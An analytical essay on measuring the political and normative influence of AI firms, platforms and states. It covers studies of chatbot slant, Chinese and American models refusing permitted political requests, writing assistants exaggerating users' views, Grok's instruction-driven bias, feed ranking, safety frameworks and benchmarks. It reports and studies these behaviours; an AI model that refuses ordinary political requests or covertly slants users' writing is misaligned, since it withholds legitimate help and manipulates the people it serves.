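Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. OpenAI alone now serves around a billion people, but that figure includes occasional users, so it is not directly comparable with a daily count. These numbers limit the first term of the formula. A few firms could reach very large audiences without buying advertisements, which no outside campaign can do.

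These figures don't show how many people any firm has persuaded or tried to persuade. Putting a billion users into the formula with the other invented inputs unchanged would give 2 million votes, but those users can't all vote in the same election. An assessor should count only users eligible to vote in the election being assessed, and should not add up the users of several chatbots, because many people use more than one. Growth in users can also mislead. If the newest users mostly want help with homework or spreadsheets, the number of people reached goes up while the share exposed goes down, and the number of votes may hardly change.

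User numbers may lead an assessor to underestimate the influence in one respect, because the trials mostly measure a single conversation, while a regular user may have hundreds in a year with a system they have come to trust. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. If they do, much more than one third of the effect could remain at the time of the decision for the people who use chatbots most.

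## Measuring influence built into models and platforms

A company with a popular product can influence opinion without running a campaign. Its chatbot may describe a president warmly or coolly, or decline to discuss him. Its writing tool may make a lukewarm sentence more enthusiastic, and its feed ranks some posts above others. Each effect may be tiny, but the product repeats it across millions of uses, and users who don't notice it have no reason to question it.

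Often nobody planned the push, so an assessor has to find out where a slant comes from before crediting anyone with it. It can enter at four points:

| Where slant enters | Who can change it | How an outsider can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, the text a model first learns from | The developer, and anyone who publishes a great deal of text | Search open datasets, and ask the same question in several languages |
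| Later training, which rewards the answers the developer prefers | The developer, and any government that regulates it | Change one detail of a request and see whether the model still refuses |
| The operator's instructions, which the model receives with each request | The company that runs the product | Remove the instructions one at a time |
| The platform's ranking of posts | The platform | Assign users to different feeds at random |

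### State media in the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the open web. Many independent publishers now make their articles harder to collect, while state-owned outlets often offer theirs for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of the consequences, five of them about China.

The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long runs of words that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so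 a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied wording.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases.

To test how such text affects a model, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect in the same direction, as did ordinary Chinese web text, so training on more Chinese text does not explain the full effect of the scripted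 articles.

The team then put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On other questions, their judgments split about evenly. The last study covered 37 countries whose languages are each spoken mainly in that country. Commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if the country's press was less free.

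The evidence is weakest in the step from Llama to the commercial models. Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without state media to see what changes, and a model's answers in Chinese might be favorable to Beijing for reasons other than state media in its training data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and base their argument on all six.

The effect may be larger in languages with little text online. State media articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million such articles. Developers can respond by filtering their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, filters its Russian-language data by topic, on the grounds that Russian law has suppressed alternatives to the official view.

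### Refusals and preferred answers

After the first stage of training, developers reward a model for some answers and discourage others, and many add filters. In China, the government influences the result. Companies must uphold "core socialist values", and the 2023 rules require them to pass a security assessment before launching a public chatbot. The regulator also audits how models handle sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed compulsory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

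Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, most 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

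A gap like this could come from Chinese training data or from weaker technology, so Pan and Xu ran two checks. Switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, which counts against training data as the whole explanation. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested that predated the 2023 rules. Its low refusal rate could reflect the absence of those rules, but it also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu say they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals.

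Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a sharper test, keeping a request identical except for the country it concerned. Chinese models refused far more often when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one, a difference that general caution can't explain. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests for criticism, even when the request was for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated many complaints but removed posts that could bring a crowd together. Liu and colleagues also found that average refusal rates by country of origin depend on which models are included, so comparing a few Chinese and American models can mislead.

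American models refuse selectively too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote every one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so companies can evidently avoid this pattern.

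Rewarding preferred answers can also produce a slant that no government asked for. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

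The writers mostly disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is that developers train models to produce what human raters favour. When the team selected drafts closer to each writer's real position, the exaggeration fell by more than half. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59 to 49 per cent, so a company that fixed the problem this way would have a less popular product.

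### Rewritten posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, looked at tools that edit or explain other people's posts. The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for a social media post, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the difference:

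bias = score of the rewritten post − score of the original

If a post scores 0.60 and its rewrite scores 0.68, the bias is 0.08. The main analysis left out rewrites that changed sides, since few users would publish those.

The models mostly pushed in the same directions, for gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism and against atheism and the death penalty, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*. Some of this may reflect a positive tone more than political leaning. In the Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B made texts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that AI made writers seem more optimistic. A positive tone would not explain the push against the death penalty, though.

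Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for this test. The models' stated views had a correlation of only 0.41 with their edits, and on atheism the two were opposed.

Up to this point Tsirtsis and colleagues were measuring what models do to text. To estimate what the edits might do to a population, they turned to a simulation. Each simulated person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

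new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the neighbours' opinions, as the AI presents them

Here λ is stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI keeps a fraction m of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion eventually shifts by the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

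If an AI has m = 0.9 and a one-off bias of 0.02, the multiplier among pliable people (λ = 0.1) is 0.9 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.7, so average opinion moves by 0.095. Among stubborn people (λ = 0.6), the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.6, so the network shrinks the bias.

The researchers also ran a more realistic simulation on a map of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60 per cent of users passed every post through Gemma, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulation used real follower links and estimated Gemma's effect from real edits, but the users' starting opinions, their stubbornness and the rate of use were assumed, and the assumed rate of use was generous. Other researchers have checked the underlying model of social influence against human behaviour, but the opinion shifts in this study were all simulated. The figure of 8.9 shows that amplification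 is possible but does not estimate how much has occurred.

### The instruction behind Grok's imbalance

The same study has the clearest example of an outsider tracing a slant to its source. X users can press "Explain this post" to get context from Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran each post five times, and Grok gave three claims per answer, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

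On pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims backed the post and 10 per cent opposed it. On pro-life posts, a majority backed the post and only 4 per cent opposed it. The statistical model estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers repeated the test, leaving out one guideline at a time. The guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it no statistically significant imbalance remained. The other three had no such effect, though one of them made Grok's claims more neutral in general.

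This is strong evidence about the instruction, but it covers only one topic, and the posts come from a dataset released in 2016. The team queried Grok through the company's developer interface and did not collect what X users saw or measure readers' opinions. The method works only if a company publishes its instructions or lets an auditor see them.

### Do users' views move?

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University had 2,582 people write short essays, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, people who used the tool ended nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 per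 cent of users who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and the list had less effect.

In the second experiment, the team recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand and warned some of them about the bias, but the warning made no difference. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One possible reason is that people with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) observed.

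Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale's range, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is as large as the effects of the best chatbots designed to persuade. But the researchers built this assistant to be one-sided, so the result shows what a company could do and probably overstates what ordinary products do now. Nobody yet knows how long the change lasts.

AI writing affects readers as well as writers. In a later experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than human-written ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most distorted how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had caused little distortion.

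### Feed ranking

Researchers have tested feed ranking on people using their own accounts, which makes the results easier to apply to real life. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. After seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed a second survey.

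For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views vary). The share of this group with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 percentage points. For people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not change their political attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

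The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This plausibly explains the asymmetry. It may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta during the 2020 election, found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. That experiment tested only removing the algorithm, which might already have had its effect. The positive result on X, however, comes from about 1,200 people who had opted out of the default feed and may be unusual. In PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers said that the effects are small by the usual conventions, but noted that people have used such feeds for years.

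*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reordering social media feeds could reduce political hostility. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either reordered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds in one of five ways or left them unchanged. Pooled, the five rankings lowered hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The study found no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents, well-being or support for political violence. The extension did not work on mobile apps, and the people posting had no reason to adapt to it, so a platform that made the same change might achieve more. Even so, an assessor who assumes that controlling a feed means controlling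 its users will greatly overestimate the platform's influence.

### An audit procedure

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the writing assistant in a popular office program slants what people write about nuclear energy. The studies above suggest five steps.

1. Choose the questions before looking at any output, preferably from a list that someone else drew up, and include some that nobody disputes. If the assistant is as keen on bicycle helmets as on reactors, its slant is enthusiasm and has little to do with energy policy.
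2. Vary the language and the wording, and run every version many times, because models give different answers to the same request. Change one detail at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with the country. If a model judges the results, have people check a sample, since the judge may have a slant of its own.
3. Compare the output with a human baseline. Human editors also sharpen a dull post, so the assessor should give some the same instructions as the assistant and count only the difference. For text that the assistant drafts from notes, the best comparison is what the same person wrote alone.
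4. Remove the operator's instructions one at a time and restore each before removing the next. If the slant survives every removal, it probably comes from training, though two instructions can also produce the same slant independently, so it is worth removing them all together once.
5. Test the effect on users. Assign people at random to the real assistant, a version without the slant, or no assistant, and survey them weeks before and weeks after. Include people new to the product, because long-standing users may already have changed, as they seem to have done on X.

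The assessor should also record the date and exact version, and test the consumer product as well as the developer interface. Pan and Xu found that some Chinese chatbots delete a whole conversation after a sensitive question, which a test through the developer interface would miss.

### Whose influence is it?

A slant is attributable to an actor to the extent that the actor could have removed it and prefers the result. X could remove the Grok instruction by deleting one line. It is less clear that X prefers the result, because the instruction doesn't mention abortion and its author may not have foreseen the effect. If X leaves the instruction in place now that the study is public, that would be evidence that the company at least doesn't mind the effect.

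The Chinese state is largely responsible for refusals in Chinese models, even though private companies build the filters. The government wrote the rules and checks compliance, and the refusals match its known worries about organised crowds. The companies also add some caution of their own. For example, DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of a nearby inscription praising Mao, and officials probably did not want that refusal.

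State media in American models' training data is a harder case. Beijing presumably likes the result, but Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and the developers chose to collect the text. For now, it is better to list China's free and plentiful state news as a power base. If officials began publishing text to train foreign models, and the models' answers changed, the state would be exercising influence.

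Some slants are not specific to one company or state. The exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues measured ran in the same direction in Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which are made by rival companies in two countries. X controls its ranking algorithm, but Elon Musk's politics can't fully explain the algorithm's slant. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the platform.

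### From slant to power

A slanted output gives an actor power only if it changes people's beliefs or actions in a way that brings about something the actor wants. The Grok audit measured only outputs. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions, and the study of X measured opinions and which accounts people follow, but none of them measured votes or policy changes. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election, but a half-point shift in opinion on the death penalty may not change how people vote.

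The influence of a model's refusals also depends on what alternatives users have. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so a refusal by DeepSeek restricts a user in Beijing more than a user in Berlin, who can quickly ask another model. Refusals can still affect people who have alternatives. Liu and colleagues cite research on Chinese censorship which found that a small inconvenience deters many users, even when determined users can get around it.

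A slant that all the leading models share may change public opinion more than any company's deliberate campaign, because it has no rival to offset it, as a campaign does. An assessor should report this effect but leave it out of every actor's score, because no single company or government could remove it.

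## Measuring influence over norms, standards and law

Assessors of normative influence cannot run randomised trials, because no government will join a control group while others try out a new rule. They can partly make up for this by studying documents. People who adopt a norm tend to borrow its wording, and people who break one usually feel they have to explain why. Both often do so in dated texts.

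### How a norm spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that a practice is wrong or required. Henry Dunant, for example, a Genevan banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. If enough states agree, the norm passes a tipping point and other states quickly adopt it in a cascade, partly to look like respectable members of the group. The last stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm without thinking about it.

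Women's suffrage took about eighty years to reach its tipping point, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, by which time twenty countries had adopted it. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards some did so without any. That change is better evidence of a cascade than the rising number of adoptions, which could also have come from many countries reaching the same conclusion independently.

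Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, though they had no theory to explain this. Some states also matter more than others. Britain and France, which made landmines, helped the campaign against them a lot by renouncing them in 1997, while countries that neither made nor used them added little by doing the same. The United States did not join the treaty banning landmines, but it explained why it needed them in Korea, which suggests that it recognised the norm.

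| Stage | Evidence | What an assessor might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Named people argue for the practice, and opponents answer them | A habit that many actors picked up for convenience |
| Cascade | Actors adopt it without pressure at home, and those who refuse offer excuses | Many actors responding to the same law or scandal |
| Internalisation | Professionals learn it in training and nobody argues about it | A rule that nobody has yet had a reason to break |

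To judge whether a particular actor brought a norm about, an assessor can take four steps.

1. Date the first statement of the norm, and look for older ones before crediting anyone with it.
2. Follow its wording and practices into other actors' texts. Arbitrary details are the most useful, for the same reason that a teacher who suspects copying looks for shared mistakes.
3. Check whether anyone changed their behaviour at a cost, such as a lost sale or a late product.
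4. Ask what would have happened otherwise, which is the baseline in Dahl's formula.

### Safety frameworks, from company policy to law

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches set thresholds. Anthropic released the first, and its rivals' frameworks and the Seoul promises followed within eight months.

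The underlying idea predates Anthropic's policy. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on developers of "foundation models", and in July seven American companies promised the White House to test models before release. Anthropic's policy added a conditional structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have a matching safeguard in place before going further. An assessor should look for this structure in later texts.

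| Text | Date | What it requires at a threshold | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Stronger safeguards, or a pause | The company |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | No release at "high" remaining risk, no further development at "critical" | The company |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No development or release if the company can't keep the risk below its own threshold | Nobody |
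| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Safeguards until the risk is acceptable, by criteria the company writes | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Whatever the company's published framework says | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Some wording passed quickly from company policy into government guidance. In October 2023, within six weeks of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the British government published a guide to safety practices whose first heading was "responsible capability scaling". Similar lists of dangers are weaker evidence of influence. OpenAI's first framework tracked cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU code's list is nearly the same, naming cyber offence, the same weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.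 But a code published by the G7 countries in October 2023 already covered weapons, cyber attack and self-replicating models, so the EU drafters could have found most of their list elsewhere.

In April 2025, three months before the EU code appeared, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The code covers that risk, which is hard to explain if OpenAI was dictating the rules.

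The promise to stop weakened as the practice spread. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to halt training whenever its safeguards fell behind, and replaced it with a narrower one that depends partly on what competitors do. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't set a point at which they must stop. They may rewrite the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December dropped the prohibition and moved close to California's text.

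One reading of this history is that the firms set the rules. They had working frameworks before any legislature required one. The laws then adopted the firms' format and let the firms choose their own thresholds, whereas regulators of aircraft or drinking water normally set the limits themselves.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way responsible practices spread between AI companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" become more interested in it. He calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top". Amodei has a strong reason to believe this account, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out a weakness in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered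 to them, which would give its rivals a false impression. If the mechanism works as Amodei says, it is also partly economic, because the companies are competing for scarce skilled researchers.

The other reading is that firms saw regulation coming and wrote the mildest version they could. The dates fit this too. Anthropic published its policy three months after the Parliament's vote and six weeks before a British summit whose hosts had asked companies for such policies. When EU negotiators agreed in early December 2023 that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, Anthropic was the only leading company with a published framework. Europe would therefore probably have some such duty even if no company had ever written a framework.

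The readings are compatible because they explain different things. Governments created the demand for rules, and the firms shaped the form those rules took. Anthropic's M is probably small for the existence of a legal duty to manage catastrophic risk and much larger for the practice of letting each company define its own thresholds. The cost test supports this division. Publishing a framework required little sacrifice from the firms, and none of the laws has made them accept a limit set by someone else.

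The federal government has so far asked for even less. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord contains no penalties, deadlines or duty to inform the public, according to Wprost's *„Unites States”. Wpadka w porozumieniu Trumpa o superinteligencji*. Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would turn voluntary promises into law, as California did.

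### The European Union's reach

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU because of the size of its market. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford sets out five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, and the regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else.

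The last condition is the doubtful one for AI. Suppose maintaining a separate European version of its product would cost a company €40 million a year. If following an EU rule outside Europe would cost €25 million a year, the company will follow the rule everywhere. If it would cost €100 million, the company will maintain two versions.

A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, before releasing it anywhere, so the evidence it prepares for EU regulators describes the same model that Americans use. Features are easier to vary by region. In 2024, Apple withheld new AI functions from European customers, and Meta withheld the versions of its Llama models that could process images. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

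Much of the Brussels Effect is economic power by the definition used here, because companies comply to keep access to customers. Imitation by foreign legislatures is better evidence of normative influence, unless the EU is offering something large in return, as it was when Turkey abolished the death penalty. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's, passed in December 2025, both sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's Act does. But South Korea's penalties are much weaker, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

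The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to follow in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these systems, and until August 2028 for those inside products that already have their own safety rules.

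The delay gives assessors a reason to separate two kinds of EU influence that people often treat as one. The EU's influence over how the largest developers document their models rests on rules that already apply, but its influence over how the rest of the world treats hiring software or medical devices is mostly a forecast, since companies have had little reason to change their products for rules that don't yet apply. If a foreign legislature copied the high-risk rules after the delay, that would be stronger evidence of influence than if it had copied them when everyone expected Europe to go first.

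### What China and the United States have won

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI, with more than 140. The higher count does not show that China had more influence, because both resolutions passed without a vote, each country backed the other's, and neither is binding.

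China followed with a global action plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Joining such a body would be weak evidence of agreement with its aims, because joining requires little of a country. Stronger evidence would be members changing a law or procurement rule to match Chinese proposals, particularly members that don't depend on Chinese loans or equipment. Use of Chinese models should be assessed separately, since a ministry may run one because it is free and good without accepting any of Beijing's views on how countries should govern AI.

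A US executive order of July 2025 set up government support for exporting American chips, models and cloud services as a package. Its stated aims include spreading American standards. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026.

Other actors have changed course at a cost to please the US government. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This easily passes the cost test, but the reward was American capital and a better chance of getting American chips, so the case belongs under economic power. To find normative influence, an assessor would need a country that follows American practice without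 expecting chips. Such a country is hard to find because the export programme offers chips to nearly every friendly government.

The two governments have also dealt with each other directly. Amodei's essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which came out of a state visit in September 2026. A hotline is modest, but neither government could easily have bought or forced the other's agreement to it, so it may be better evidence of a shared norm than either UN resolution.

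### Who defines safety, and who writes the tests

An actor can also shape a rule by defining its terms. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable to whom. The documents present risk as vast and urgent, and as something to manage through constant monitoring and gradual product releases. That framing makes the company the natural manager, since only the company can monitor its own systems.

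De and colleagues' close, critical reading of the documents can't establish that anyone else adopted the companies' definition. The tracing procedure can help. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through routes such as weapons, cyber attack or escape from the developer's control. This definition resembles the lists in company frameworks. It excludes biased hiring decisions and harm to a user's mental health, which critics of the companies often put first, though other laws may cover them. The match is consistent with corporate influence, but academic researchers and campaigners had warned legislators about the same catastrophic risks for years.

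A state can order its officials to use a new term. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence and reports, and to draft a new legal definition within 60 days. Civil servants will comply because the president has authority over them in Weber's sense. Their compliance is not evidence of normative influence, which depends on whether people outside the government adopt the term. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for something else, a system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.

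Tests of AI systems carry influence of a similar kind. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that whoever controls the leading benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, has power over the accepted account of AI progress. In their model, a test score differs from a system's true quality in two ways:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias creeps in when, for example, test questions leak into the training data. The validity of the whole benchmark is a weighted sum of how well each question separates the best models from one another:

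value of a question = closeness of its difficulty to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0, for a secret question, to 1, for one that developers have fully trained for. Suppose a new question of the right difficulty has a value of 1. If its exposure rises to 0.5, its value halves. If models then improve and its closeness to the right difficulty falls to 0.2, its value drops to 0.1. When every question loses value like this, scores quickly get noisier, because halving validity quadruples the variance from noise.

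A benchmark needs a steady supply of hard, secret questions, and only a few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private producers will invest too little in good questions because they bear the full cost but capture only part of the benefit. They recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing them. Their evidence on how scarce the experts are comes from micro1, which supplies such experts and has an interest in their scarcity, but the argument about incentives does not depend on those data.

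Benchmark designers exert influence through the weight they give each skill in the overall score. If they give most of the weight to mathematics, a company that is good at mathematics leads the table, and its rivals have a reason to train for it. To measure that influence, an assessor could check whether developers changed what they trained for, or delayed a release, because of a result. A mention in a press release is weaker evidence, because a company can publish one without changing how it develops or releases its models.

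A technical measure written into law may become outdated as the technology changes. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer. California's duties still apply to a large company that has trained even one model above the threshold, but the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

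Outside evaluators face a different limit, because the company they examine decides what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic may well be right, but readers still have to take the reasoning on trust.

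### Pacing the frontier, a norm at the proposal stage

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether to limit their own progress. Nobody knows yet whether this debate will lead to a norm, so it is a good case for practicing how to judge influence without hindsight.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In March 2023, an open letter had already called for a six-month pause, and by June 2026 Anthropic had pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. An assessor can therefore credit Amodei with the phrase and with making the idea more prominent, but not with inventing it.

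The phrase spread within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He linked to Amodei's essay and wrote of "future pacing efforts", quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

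Amodei wanted to control how fast models improve, whereas OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It appeared a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The two companies were evidently working on their texts at the same time, so an assessor shouldn't infer from the order of publication alone that one text led to the other. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

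Amodei's essay is more specific. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*, he wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, evaluators inside companies, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor, and safety thresholds for further progress.

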